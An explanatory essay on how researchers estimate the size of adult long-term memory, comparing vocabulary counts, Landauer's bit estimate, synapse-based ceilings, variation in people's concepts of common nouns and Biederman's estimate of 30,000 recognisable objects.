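# How many concepts and facts does an adult human mind store?

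## What counts as a stored concept, fact or bit

Long-term memory is what a person retains for minutes to decades. *How Big Is Human-Memory, or On Being Just Useful Enough* (Dudai, 1997) cites work on its size from as early as 1879. Estimates vary widely. By one count an adult knows about 42,000 words, and by another an adult can tell apart about 30,000 kinds of object by sight. Landauer (1986) estimated that memory holds about 10^9 bits, or roughly 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) recounts estimates as high as 10^15 bits, based on the brain's synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals.

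The last of these numbers is a million times larger than Landauer's, yet all four could be correct because they measure different things, so it makes no sense to average them. The word count is the number of labels a person knows, and the count of object kinds is the number of categories a person can tell apart using sight and memory. Landauer estimated how much information memory must hold to explain how people perform on tests, while synapse counts are used to estimate how much the brain might be able to store.

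Dudai thought the question was as much at fault as the answers. He asked what an item in long-term memory is, and how a researcher could be sure of measuring "memory capacity and not merely the occasional ability to tap it". The first problem concerns units and the second concerns tests, since a person may know something but fail to produce it on the day, or may give an answer they had never stored.

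One reason Landauer gave for his estimate was that it would indicate how much a robot must know to match a person. The figure also matters to anyone who wants to check an artificial world model, which is a system's internal representation of what exists and what leads to what. A large team could read through an inventory of tens of thousands of concepts, but nobody could read 10^15 bits.

### Three units and one dog

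A concept is a mental representation that groups things, events or properties and that a person can apply to new cases. Someone with the concept of a dog can meet an unfamiliar breed and still class it as a dog. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this representation from the "conception", the information a person stores with it, such as a typical example, some remembered instances, what the thing is for, and a rough theory of why it is as it is. The distinction matters for counting because a vet and a six-year-old may each have one concept of a dog, even though the vet's conception is many times larger.

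Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are things in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) covers the views that they are mental representations, that they are abilities (such as telling cats from other animals and drawing conclusions about cats), and that they are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which could exist even if no human ever grasped them. Only the abstract view would complicate a count, because it allows for concepts that nobody has, and a researcher would have to count only those that a given person grasps. The choice between representations and abilities makes less difference in practice, because every tester infers which concepts people have from what they can do.

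Words are the most convenient proxy for concepts, but an imperfect one. "Bark" can mean the sound a dog makes or the outer layer of a tree, and "school" can mean a building or an institution. People also seem to have concepts for which they have no word, and they can have two concepts of the same thing without realising it, as Babylonian astronomers did with Venus. People can also make up categories for an occasion, such as things to sell at a garage sale. These have no limit, so anyone counting concepts has to leave them out and count only those a person already has, which usually means those with a single word. Concepts of individuals need a separate count. Many theorists accept that people can have a concept of Ursula von der Leyen, but a count of kinds will miss it because she is not a kind of thing.

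A fact is a statement that a person knows to be true and that links two or more concepts or individuals, such as "dogs bark" or "Paris is the capital of France." Psychologists assign facts to semantic memory, which Andonovski and Michaelian (2025), in *Memory*, describe as a system for general knowledge of the world, including the meanings of words. It differs from episodic memory, the recollection of events that one lived through, and from procedural memory, which covers skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* gives the examples of remembering that Descartes died in Sweden (semantic), remembering yesterday's argument about Descartes (episodic) and remembering how to play chess (procedural). Counts of facts exclude skills, and so does Landauer's estimate in bits, since, as Merkle notes, he did not measure what a person takes in while learning to ride a bicycle. Counts of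 facts also exclude false beliefs, although a person who thinks that arthritis is a disease of the muscles has stored something that presumably takes up as much room as the truth would have.

Landauer wrote that psychologists naturally think in facts or "chunks" (groups of items that a person treats as one), but that neither has the properties a unit of measurement needs. Facts, unlike metres, have no standard size. "The dog is old and brown" might be one fact or two, and it is hard to say whether it is bigger or smaller than "dogs descend from wolves". Two researchers could agree completely about what a person knows, and one could still count several times as many facts as the other.

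A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Since n bits distinguish 2^n options, picking one of N equally likely options takes log2(N) bits. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 42,000 takes about 15.4 bits if every word is equally likely. Bits can be added together, and they can measure pictures and tunes as well as sentences.

The number of bits in a fact depends on the alternatives. If someone answers "yes" when asked whether dogs can swim, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit. If the person must instead produce the sentence "dogs can swim" from nothing, and we treat every string of three words from the same vocabulary as equally likely, the sentence carries 3 × 15.4, or about 46 bits. The person's knowledge of dogs is the same in both cases. Landauer dealt with this by tying the measure to performance. His functional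 information is the number of bits that memory must carry from study to test to explain how well people do. Merkle compares it to the traffic on a telephone line from the past to the future.

The table counts the knowledge of one woman, who has kept a terrier for ten years, in different units. Her knowledge is the same in every row, but the counts differ widely.

| Unit | What goes into the count | Result |
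|---|---|---|
| Word, in its dictionary form | dog, puppy, terrier, spaniel, poodle, bark | 6 |
| Everyday kind of object | dog | 1 |
| Fact | dogs bark; a puppy is a young dog; chocolate harms dogs; the neighbour's spaniel is called Otto; and so on | dozens or thousands, depending on where the counter stops |
| Bit | whatever she needs to give right answers about dogs and to tell her own dog's face and bark from others | depends on how many others, and how similar they are |

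Even the 1 depends on the choice to count at what psychologists call the basic level, the everyday level at which people name an object first ("dog", rather than "animal" or "terrier"). Counting terriers, spaniels and poodles separately as well would raise it to 4. Much of what the owner knows best, such as the sound her dog makes when a stranger is at the door, appears in the table only under bits, because she could not put it into a sentence.

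### Stored knowledge and knowledge worked out on demand

People can say at once that a giraffe has no driving licence, though almost nobody has ever considered the question. They know that giraffes are animals and that only people hold licences, and they infer the answer from that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same point with zebras, which most people believe do not wear overcoats in the wild. He used the example to object to the idea that every belief is a representation in the head, since people have a million such beliefs that they have never thought about.

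The usual way to decide which beliefs count as stored is to divide them by status. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on belief, a belief is occurrent while a person is thinking of it, standing while it is stored, and tacit when the person has never considered it but would assent because it follows easily from other beliefs. Tacit beliefs take up no storage, and their number is unlimited, since anyone who can add is ready to believe that 245 + 382 = 627, along with every other sum of that sort. The number of facts a person would agree to therefore doesn't indicate how many are stored.

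A mind can store fewer facts if it works some out from others, and how many fewer depends on how it organises what it keeps. For example, a mind might know 1,000 kinds of animal and 50 facts that are true of all of them, such as that they breathe. It would need 50,000 entries to list every fact under every kind, but only 1,050 to store the facts once under "animal" and link each kind to "animal". It could answer the same questions either way.

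Some theorists think that people keep beliefs in separate fragments, with several copies of the same belief in different places. Others compare the store to a map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of moving a mountain north on a map, which also changes its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis, without separate edits. Such a map holds a great many facts but contains no sentences to count. Dispositionalist philosophers hold that to believe something just is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. If they are right, there may be no list of stored beliefs to count, though a researcher could still measure in bits how much a person's past learning shapes their answers.

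Testers can distinguish stored facts from inferred ones by asking for facts that nobody could derive, such as that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey or that the spaniel next door is named Otto. If a person answers correctly and is unlikely to have guessed, the answer must have been stored. Asking whether spaniels breathe reveals much less, because a person can infer the answer from knowing that animals breathe.

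### Recognition and recall

In a recall test, a person has to produce the item. In a recognition test, the person is given the item and either decides whether they have come across it before or picks it out from among others. People can often recognize an item they failed to recall, such as a forgotten name they then see in print, so the researcher's choice of test affects the estimate of how much a person has stored.

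*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) gave the standard account of the difference between available information, which is in storage, and accessible information, which the person can retrieve under the conditions of the test. Tulving and Pearlstone read lists of words to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area, giving a category name before each word or group of words ("weapons", then "bomb, cannon"). At the test, half of the students who had heard a given list wrote down what they could on numbered lines, while the other half also had the category names in front of them. Since both halves had learned the list under the same conditions, any real advantage for the students with cues had to come from words that the others had also stored but could not retrieve. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words missing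 from unaided recall were intact in memory.

This experiment illustrates Dudai's worry about the "occasional ability to tap" memory, and it counts against using unaided recall to measure how much is stored. If the dog owner tried to list every breed she knows, she would stop long before she had named them all.

Recognition tests produce errors in the other direction, partly because people can guess. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, where a person picks the previously seen item from a pair, somebody who remembers nothing will score about 50%, and a score of 80% may mean that the person remembered 60% of the items and guessed right on half the rest. Recognition also demands less than recall. Tulving and Pearlstone pointed out that a person must reproduce the whole item in recall but is shown it in recognition, which is why they compared two kinds of recall instead of comparing recall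 with recognition. Choosing correctly from a pair takes at most one bit, while producing one word out of 42,000 takes about 15. So recognition tests tend to yield long lists of items with little evidence about what the person knows of each. Someone can recognise "farrier" as an English word without knowing that a farrier shoes horses.

### Floors and ceilings

A high score on a memory test sets only a lower bound on capacity. If people can pick out every item in a set, memory can hold at least that many items, and possibly many more. Writing in The Psychologist about their work on memory for pictures, Brady and colleagues said they had raised "only the lower bound of what is possible". A low score doesn't set an upper bound, because the people tested might have paid too little attention or the test might have offered too few cues.

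Researchers estimate an upper limit on the brain's storage by counting the parts that could hold memories and multiplying by what each could store. *Artificial Stupidity*, an article on how to limit machines to human-like abilities, gives the simplest version, at one bit for each synapse. It adds that some synapses may encode several bits, which would raise the total, and that synapses are not fully independent of one another, which would lower it. Merkle makes a more basic objection, arguing that the brain is highly redundant and that the existence of a great many synapses does not show that all of them contribute to memory.

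Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits fits neither description exactly. Like a floor, it rests on what people remembered in tests, but he had to extrapolate from short experiments to a whole life, and Merkle thinks the figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Time also limits how much a person can store. According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, the capacity of long-term memory appears to be essentially unlimited, or limited only by how much a person can take in over a lifetime. Since a brain has a finite number of parts, "unlimited" here must mean that people do not seem to fill their memory before they die. This is plausible because eighty years of sixteen-hour days contain about 1.7 billion waking seconds, so filling 10^15 bits would require storing roughly 600,000 bits per waking second.

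## How many words adults know

### From a sample of words to a total

To estimate how many words somebody knows, a researcher chooses a list of words, tests the person on a random sample from it, and multiplies the share they know by the length of the list. Someone who knows half the sample from a 60,000-word list probably knows about 30,000 words on it. Most researchers use recognition tests, in which people say whether they know each word. Each answer takes a second or two, so a researcher can test many people on many words.

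People say yes too often, either because they want to look well read or because they mistake an unfamiliar word for one they have met. Researchers therefore mix in invented words that look like real ones. Each "yes" to an invented word lowers the person's score, because it indicates how freely they are guessing.

The figure of 42,000 words comes from a test of this kind. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) showed each person 67 real words and 33 invented ones. Someone who says yes to 50 of the real words (74.6%) and one of the invented words (3.0%) scores 74.6 − 3.0 = 71.6%. (Brysbaert and colleagues give 71.3% for the same example, apparently because of a slip in dividing 1 by 33.) Their list had 61,800 words, so this person's estimated vocabulary is 0.716 × 61,800, or about 44,200 words.

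The subtraction is only a rough correction. If a person knows a share k of the list and says yes to a share g of the strings they don't know, they will say yes to k + (1 − k)g of the real words and g of the invented ones. The difference is k(1 − g), which falls further below k as g rises. The error is small for the careful person in the example, whose more exact figure would be 73.8%. But someone who knows 60% of the words and says yes to three in ten unfamiliar strings would score only 42%.

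A single sitting of the test, with 67 real words and 33 invented ones, also has a standard error of about six percentage points, or nearly 4,000 words. This makes it a poor measure of one person's vocabulary, though the errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people.

### Why earlier estimates ran from 10,000 to 200,000

Researchers have published vocabulary estimates since at least 1891, and their figures for educated English speakers differ by a factor of about twenty. The biggest cause is that researchers count different things.

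In 1946, G. W. Hartmann produced one of the highest estimates. As Brysbaert and colleagues recount, he took 50 words from the unabridged Merriam-Webster dictionary, one from the same position on every fortieth page, and asked 106 undergraduates to explain them with no time limit. They explained 26.9 on average. The dictionary had about 400,000 entries, so each word explained counted for 8,000, and Hartmann concluded that the students knew 215,000 words.

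*How Large Can a Receptive Vocabulary Be?* (Goulden, Nation and Read, 1990) used a later edition of the dictionary, which had over 450,000 words according to its preface. Counting inflected forms (runs, ran) together with their dictionary form (run) reduced this to 267,000 lemmas. Removing names and repeated spellings left 208,000, of which only 54,000 were base words. The rest were mostly compounds like "flowerpot" and derived words like "effortlessly". Goulden, Nation and Read tested 20 university graduates in New Zealand on samples of the base words and estimated that the graduates knew 17,200 on average, with a range from 13,200 to 20,700.

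Hartmann's students knew 54% of the words in their sample. The New Zealand graduates knew only 32% of theirs, even though they had the easier task of saying which words they knew. The graduates scored lower because common base words have many relatives. Brysbaert and colleagues found 325 lemmas on their list that contain "man" (repairman, congressman, craftsmanship) and only four that belong with "foramen", an anatomical term for an opening in a bone. Knowing "man" can therefore help with 325 words in a count of lemmas, but with only one in a count of base words.

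Many of these extra words are probably not stored separately. Someone who knows "flower" and "pot" can explain "flowerpot" the first time they see it. Hartmann's figure of 215,000 may be a fair estimate of how many words his students could explain, but it is too high as a count of the words they had learned.

The number of words people encounter gives a rough check on how many they could know. Brysbaert and colleagues started from a finding that people speak about 16,000 words a day and assumed that they hear as many. At that rate, a 20-year-old who got all their language from conversation would have met about 234 million words, most of them repeats. Using a formula for how the number of distinct words grows with the length of a text, they estimated that only 84,000 would be distinct strings of letters, including names and inflected forms. The figure was 292,000 for an imaginary person who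 had read for sixteen hours a day since birth, so Hartmann's students could hardly have met 215,000 dictionary entries, let alone learned them.

The type of test matters as well, though less than the list. In *Vocabulary size revisited*, Treffers-Daller and Milton (2013) gave the New Zealand words to 178 undergraduates at three British universities and asked them to explain every word they claimed to know. The first-years averaged about 9,800 word families (a family is a base word plus its inflected and derived forms, such as govern, governor and government). Students gave about 4.2 wrong explanations each; one thought that "nubile" meant quick on one's feet. Correctly explaining one of the 50 more frequent words in the test added 500 words to a student's total, and explaining one of the 221 rarer words added 100. Treffers-Daller and Milton estimated that accepting the mistaken claims would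 have raised the result by perhaps 2,000 words, which is close to the most that 4.2 mistakes could add. That covers only part of the gap between 9,800 and 17,200. Some of the rest may be due to age and education, since the New Zealanders were older and had already graduated. The British students may also have claimed fewer words because they knew that someone would check.

Their results also show that knowledge drops quickly as words become rarer. On average the British students knew about 4,700 of the 5,000 most frequent words, 3,300 of the next 5,000, and 800 of the 5,000 after that. Adding rarer words to a list therefore adds progressively less to the total, provided that the sample is fair. In *Using dictionaries to estimate vocabulary size*, Nation (1993) set out the steps for sampling from a dictionary and concluded that most published estimates were misleading because researchers had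 not followed them. Hartmann's method, for example, favors common words, because they tend to have the longest entries and a fixed position on the page is more likely to fall within a long entry.

### The Ghent count

Brysbaert and colleagues wanted a list of words that a non-specialist might care to know. Dictionaries and Scrabble lists contain thousands of names for plants, insects and chemicals, so the researchers built their own list of 61,800 lemmas from word frequencies in film and television subtitles and from the word lists of spell checkers. They then grouped the lemmas into word families as broadly as they could, splitting nearly every compound into its parts, which gave 18,269 families. They say that less strict criteria could easily have given 20,000 or even 25,000.

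In all, 221,268 people took the test online. Each sitting used a new random sample of the list, so together the participants covered all of it. Some people came back more than 100 times, so Brysbaert and colleagues counted only each person's first three sittings.

The median 20-year-old native speaker of American English knew 68.0% of the lemmas, or 42,000, and 60.8% of the word families, or 11,100. The lowest 5% knew fewer than about 27,000 lemmas and the highest 5% more than about 52,000, although some of this spread must be noise from the short test. People with more education knew more words, and most of the difference arose during the years of study.

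The median 60-year-old knew 78.0% of the lemmas, or 48,200, which is 6,200 more than the median 20-year-old. Brysbaert and colleagues attribute the difference to learning about one new lemma every two days, and add that people rarely seem to forget that a word exists. This is plausible, but they compared people of different ages rather than following the same people for forty years. If older people with small vocabularies were less inclined than younger ones to take an online word test, the growth would look larger than it is.

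The total of 4,200 multiword expressions has a weaker basis, because the test did not include any. These are phrases such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning can't be worked out from the parts. Other researchers had found 505 of them among the 5,000 most frequent words of English, so Brysbaert and colleagues added 10% to the count of lemmas. This assumes that the proportion is the same among rare words.

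The 42,000 also excludes names and inflected forms. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that a 20-year-old would understand about 71,400 word forms if "runs" and "ran" counted separately from "run", since each lemma has about 1.7 forms on average. Names are harder to estimate. Someone who reads a lot might come across hundreds of thousands of them, but the Ghent researchers think people know tens of thousands at most and perhaps only thousands. They had tested Dutch speakers on the names of fiction writers, using the same method as for words, and few people knew more than 500 of the 15,000 authors in a local library's collection.

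Most importantly, participants only had to say yes to a word. Brysbaert and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge they measured "can be as shallow as knowing that the word exists", and they treat their figures as upper estimates. They estimate that people can use fewer than half of these words themselves, as opposed to understanding them when others do.

### Newer counts in English, Czech and Polish

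The Ghent figures are still the usual reference, and *The German Auditory and Image (GAudI) vocabulary test*, published in 2025, opens with them. Several newer counts are higher.

One estimate comes from the website myvocab.info, whose 40-question test adjusts its difficulty to each person's answers. Its *Vocabulary Size of English Speakers*, updated in October 2026, reports a median of 17,100 word families among 29,000 native speakers. The median is 16,000 at age 22, and adults over 35 know 20,300 on average. Brysbaert and colleagues found 11,100 at age 20 and 13,400 at age 60.

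The difference between the myvocab and Ghent results seems to come mostly from their word lists. The myvocab page follows a count of at least 28,000 word families in English, while the Ghent study reduced its list to 18,269. If myvocab's scale runs to 28,000, its 22-year-olds know 57% of the families and its over-35s about 73%. The Ghent figures are 61% at age 20 and 73% at age 60, so the two groups seem to know about the same share of English. People who seek out a vocabulary test online may know more words than most, but both groups had done so. The myvocab page warns that results from different vocabulary tests can't be compared.

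Self-selection seems to have raised the Ghent scores a little. For *The ECOLANG Multimodal Corpus of adult-child and adult-adult Language*, a collection of recorded conversations, researchers gave the Ghent test to recruited participants. The two groups averaged 64% and 65%, with individual scores between 36% and 84%. These averages correspond to about 40,000 of the 61,800 lemmas on the list. The gap from 42,000 is small, but the comparison is loose because the two samples may differ in age and education.

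Blahuš, Jakubíček and colleagues, in *Vocabulary Size of Czech Native Speakers* (2025), estimated a vocabulary of at least 57,150 headwords. They sorted the 100,000 most frequent strings from Czech web pages into four frequency bands and took a sample from each. Native speakers labelled each sampled string with a category such as proper Czech word, unknown word, misspelling or name. The test included no invented words, but the researchers deducted words that failed a later check by more experienced annotators. Most of the annotators were linguistics students in their twenties, who are likely to know a lot of words.

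The 57,150 is also slightly too high because it is a plain average over four bands that range from 15,000 to 35,000 strings. Weighting each band by its size gives about 55,800. But the annotators still accepted a third of the strings in the rarest band, so a longer list would have raised the total. Blahuš and colleagues acknowledge this and make the same criticism of the Dutch and English studies. Brysbaert and colleagues had argued that doubling their list would change little, because it already included nearly every word that ordinary people know. The Czech data don't settle the question for English, where the list-makers chose their words by hand, but they do show how much the result can depend on where a list stops.

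In *The Polish vocabulary size test* (2025), Fokin, Płużyczka and Golovin, who also wrote the myvocab page, found that native speakers scored an average of 75,125 words, with a range of 19,556 to 122,693. Their 30-question test places a person on a scale of difficulty and converts the position to a number of words, using the frequency ranks of the test words and an assumed total of 140,000 words in Polish, taken from a large dictionary. No score can exceed that total. Accepting invented words triggers a warning but does not lower the score, although the researchers excluded people who accepted too many. They also excluded native speakers whose scores were implausibly low for the group, which raises the average.

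| Source | List | What people had to do | Words known | Share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann, 1946 | 400,000 dictionary entries | explain the word | 215,000 | 54% |
| Goulden, Nation and Read | 54,000 base words | say whether they knew it | 17,200 | 32% |
| Brysbaert and colleagues, age 20 | 61,800 lemmas | say whether they knew it, with invented words | 42,000 | 68% |
| Brysbaert and colleagues, age 20 | 18,269 families | the same test | 11,100 | 61% |
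| Blahuš and colleagues | 100,000 Czech strings | mark it as a word or not | 57,150 | 57% |
| Fokin and colleagues | 140,000 Polish words (assumed) | say whether they knew it, and sometimes pick a synonym | 75,125 | 54% |
| myvocab.info, age 22 | 28,000 families (assumed) | answer 40 questions of adjusted difficulty | 16,000 | 57% |

In every row but one, people know between 54% and 68% of the list, though the lists differ in length by a factor of more than twenty. The totals therefore depend at least as much on the lists as on the people. Totals in different languages are also hard to compare. German researchers who used a list of 117,000 lemmas found that adults knew 73,000, a number that is high partly because German writes more of its compounds as single words. The Ghent total excludes "washing machine" because it is two words, but a German total can include *Waschmaschine*.

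A much lower figure, about 8,000, comes from studying texts instead of testing people. *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025) estimates the size of a "kernel lexicon", the part of the vocabulary whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. This measures how people use words, and it doesn't conflict with their recognising five times as many. Language Log's *Why estimating vocabulary size by counting words is (nearly) impossible* (2015) explains why texts can't yield an upper limit. Most words are rare, so new ones keep turning up however long the text. Nearly four million words into a run of sixteen books, Dickens is still using forms that haven't appeared earlier in the run.

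The rarity of most words also means that people with vocabularies of the same size know different words. Westbury (2017), in *On How Many Words We Know*, describes Michael Ramscar and colleagues' argument that beyond a common core, vocabulary depends on a person's work and interests, so that a musician and a physician each know many words that the other doesn't. They concluded that a small sample of words can't reveal the size of an adult's vocabulary. This objection is stronger against a single fixed list of 50 words than against the Ghent test, which could show any word from its list, and Westbury considers the Ghent result almost certainly the best estimate so far. But the test still misses words that aren't on its list, which are the ones that specialists know. *An experimental and computational study of an Estonian single-person word naming* (2025) similarly points out that large collections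 of text overstate what any one speaker knows, because they combine words from many writers' hobbies and professions.

The median 20-year-old knows 42,000 lemmas from a list of 61,800, so two such people must know at least 22,200 of the same lemmas. Their exact overlap can't be calculated from these totals.

### From words to concepts

Words are an imperfect proxy for concepts, and the Ghent figures give some idea of how much a word count could overestimate or underestimate the number of concepts.

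Some words stand for several concepts. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that about 5% of words have unrelated meanings, as "second" and "sack" do, which would add about 2,100 concepts to a vocabulary of 42,000 words. This estimate leaves out words with related senses, such as "school", which are much more common. *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* attributes these to people extending existing words to new ideas instead of inventing new ones, and notes that languages differ in which senses they group under one word. So the number of concepts covered by a vocabulary of a given size varies between languages.

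Other words add little or nothing to the number of concepts. English has about 300 function words, such as "the" and "of", which hold sentences together and mostly don't name kinds of thing. "Nominal" and "nominally" are two lemmas but arguably one concept. Counting families instead of lemmas removes this duplication but creates a worse problem, because it groups "repairman" and "congressman" under "man", although they are different concepts. The 11,100 families are almost certainly too few to match the concepts that a 20-year-old can express in a single word. The 42,000 lemmas may be too many, especially if they include words the person has merely seen.

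Neither number includes concepts that have no word, or concepts of individual people and places. Estimates of how many kinds of object people recognise have the same gap when they are based on the nouns in a dictionary. A word count also doesn't measure how much a person knows about each thing, so converting it into bits requires an estimate of how much memory a meaning takes up. The 2021 review *Avoiding Conflict* cites several researchers who argue that words capture little of the richness of the concepts behind them.

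### One noun, several concepts

Two people who know the same word may attach different concepts to it. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count these variants in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and assigned each person one of ten animals or one of ten politicians as a target. Each person then saw 36 pairs drawn from the same group and chose which member of each pair was more like the target. For example, someone assigned "finch" chose whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person went through all the pairs twice.

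When asked again, people gave the same answer in 88% of cases, but two different people agreed only about half of the time. People answering at random would also have agreed with themselves only about half of the time, so the disagreements seem to reflect stable differences between people.

To find out how many variants there were, Marti and colleagues sorted the roughly 90 people who had judged each target into groups with similar answers, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Their statistical model assumes that a new person is more likely to join a large group than a small one and has a small chance of starting a new group, so it favours few groups unless the answers differ enough to support more. It also allows for the rate at which people answered repeated questions inconsistently. They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal, and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

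A sample of 90 people will miss rare variants. Marti and colleagues estimated how many by borrowing a method that ecologists use to judge how many species they have failed to catch. In its basic form, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 90 people fall into ten groups, of which four have a single member and two have a pair, the estimate is 10 + (89/90) × 16/4, or about 14. A large number of loners suggests that there are more variants still to find. With an extended version of this formula, Marti and colleagues put the number of variants in the population at between 5 and 50 per target, and they summarise the result as at least ten to thirty for common nouns.

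In a second version of the study, they asked 1,000 people whether features such as "smart", "slippery" or "majestic" applied to the same animals and politicians. They found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

That example raises a doubt about what the groups are. Two people can know the same things about seals but differ in whether they find them graceful. Likewise, somebody who thinks first of habitat will compare a penguin with a whale, while somebody who thinks first of ancestry will compare it with a chicken, though both may know that penguins are birds that swim. If we distinguish a concept from the conception that a person stores with it, most of these differences are in the conception, and both people have the same concept of a penguin.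 Marti and colleagues do not draw the distinction this way. They acknowledge that similarity depends on the respect in which people compare things, and that people may have understood feature words like "interesting" differently, but they argue that a stable difference in answers still indicates some difference in what people have in mind.

The number of groups is also uncertain. If people differ by degrees, for instance in how much weight they give to habitat, a method that looks for separate groups will still divide that continuous range into groups. Marti and colleagues say that more questions would probably reveal more variants. It is safer to conclude that people's ideas of a common noun vary measurably than that there are ten or thirty versions of it.

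This limits what a vocabulary total can reveal about shared knowledge, though it doesn't change how many concepts one person has, since each participant presumably had one concept of a finch. Marti and colleagues estimated that two people picked at random had a 14% to 70% chance of falling into the same group for the animals, and a 13% to 33% chance for the politicians. *Mind Melds* points out that a common language still requires at least some agreement in concepts.

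The participants were mostly unaware of the variation. After each choice, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they guessed about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. Someone who checked an artificial system's concept of a seal against their own could easily make the same mistake and mark the system wrong for an answer that many other people would have given.

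## How many kinds of objects and how many faces people recognise

A vocabulary includes thousands of words for things nobody can see, such as "nominal", and omits things people recognise but have no word for. Counting the kinds of object people can tell apart by sight would avoid both problems, but researchers have mostly counted words for objects instead. The usual figure, about 30,000, comes from a few paragraphs and a footnote in *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987), a long paper about something else.

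### How Biederman arrived at 30,000

The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed an explanation for how people recognise objects so quickly, even from odd angles or when partly hidden. He suggested that the visual system divides an object into simple solid parts, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and compares their arrangement with descriptions in memory. For example, a cylinder with a curved handle is a cup if the handle is on the side and a pail if it is over the top. Biederman called the parts geons and argued that people need only 36 of them.

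To show that 36 parts could describe everything people recognise, he needed a rough idea of how many objects that is. He looked for a "liberal estimate", because if the parts could describe more objects than people recognise, they could certainly describe the actual number.

Biederman first estimated the number of basic-level names, such as "chair" and "elephant", from three sources. The first was the guesses of several linguists and cognitive psychologists, which ranged from 300 to 1,000. The second was the vocabulary of a typical six-year-old, who can name most of the objects around them. Such a child knows fewer than 10,000 words, and about a tenth of those are nouns for concrete, countable things, which makes fewer than 1,000. For the third, Biederman took 30 pages of Webster's Seventh New Collegiate dictionary and counted the nouns for objects that people could readily identify and that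 did not come under another noun. He included "penguin" and "ostrich" but left out "wood thrush", because people could not readily tell one from a sparrow. He found an average of 1.4 such nouns per page and, for a dictionary of 1,200 pages, gave a total of 1,600 (the exact product is 1,680).

Biederman's dictionary sample is the only count behind his estimate of 30,000, and it was small. An average of 1.4 nouns per page over 30 pages means he found about 42. Chance could easily move that count up or down by six or seven, so another 30 pages might have given a total of 1,400 or 1,900. In the main text he wrote that there are fewer than 1,500 common categories, slightly below his dictionary figure. He then doubled 1,500 to 3,000 to allow for errors and for categories that only some people have.

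Next, Biederman multiplied the 3,000 categories by the number of visually distinct types in each. In his theory, people store a separate description for each arrangement of parts, so a floor lamp and a desk lamp need two descriptions. Giraffes and elephants have one type or a few. Dogs have more because people have bred them to vary. Cups have a few types, and lamps have perhaps 15 or more. He assumed an average of 10 types per category, which gave him a total of 30,000, but he did not count the types in any sample of categories.

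The total rises and falls in proportion to that assumption, as the table shows for multipliers of 3, 10 and 30.

| Basic-level categories | 3 types each | 10 types each | 30 types each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (Biederman's figure before doubling) | 4,500 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| 3,000 (after doubling) | 9,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |

His own examples suggest a multiplier below 10. He thought almost all natural categories have only one or a few types, and lamps were the only category for which he gave a number above ten. He also noted that people in his laboratory found very stylised or unusual examples extremely hard to identify at a glance. A shop may sell hundreds of lamp designs without its customers having stored a description of each.

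Biederman checked his estimate of 30,000 objects by working out how fast a person would have to learn them. Someone who knew that many at 18, the age of most people in his experiments, would have learned about 4.5 a day since birth. He considered this rate reasonable for a child, because it is close to the fastest rate at which children learn words between the ages of two and six, but too fast for an adult. A six-year-old who knew 30,000 objects would have learned 13.5 a day, or about one per waking hour. He concluded that the estimate was somewhat generous.

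The check can rule out very large totals, since knowing 300,000 objects at 18 would mean learning 45 a day. It does little to choose between the totals in the table, because 9,000 objects would take 1.4 a day and 90,000 about 14, the same rate as for the six-year-old. It is also not obvious that the rate of word learning limits how fast people learn objects. A child might learn what a new kind of lamp looks like from a single glance, without learning a word for it.

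The 30,000 also covers less than people often assume. Biederman limited his theory to objects with definite boundaries, which excludes sand, water and snow, and he set faces aside. His multiplier counts shapes, so fifteen types of lamp add fifteen to the total even though a person may have a single concept of a lamp. The 1,500 to 3,000 basic-level categories are therefore a better figure to compare with the 42,000 words that a 20-year-old knows. They equal at most about 7% of the words, which is plausible because most words do not name a kind of object at the everyday level.

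### Possible shapes and known shapes

Biederman's paper contains a much larger number, 154 million, but that is how many different objects can be built from three geons, not an estimate of how many objects people know.

Koralus's (2008) lecture slides, *Biederman's Recognition-by-Components (RBC) Theory of Image Recognition*, list the four properties that produce the 36 geons. The edges of a part's cross-section are straight or curved (2 options). The cross-section has one of three degrees of symmetry (3). Along the length of the part, the cross-section stays the same size, widens, or widens and then narrows (3). The part's axis is straight or curved (2). This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations.

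Biederman then counted the ways of joining two parts. One part can be larger than the other, smaller, or about equal (3 options). It can sit above, below or beside the other, but he thought this mattered for only about 80% of objects, so he counted 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 options. The parts can meet end to end or end to side (2), and the join can be on a long or short surface of the first part (2) and of the second (2). This gives 3 × 2.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 57.6 ways of joining, and 36 × 36 × 57.6 gives about 74,600 objects with two parts. Adding a third part multiplies this by 36 × 57.6, which gives 154 million objects with three parts.

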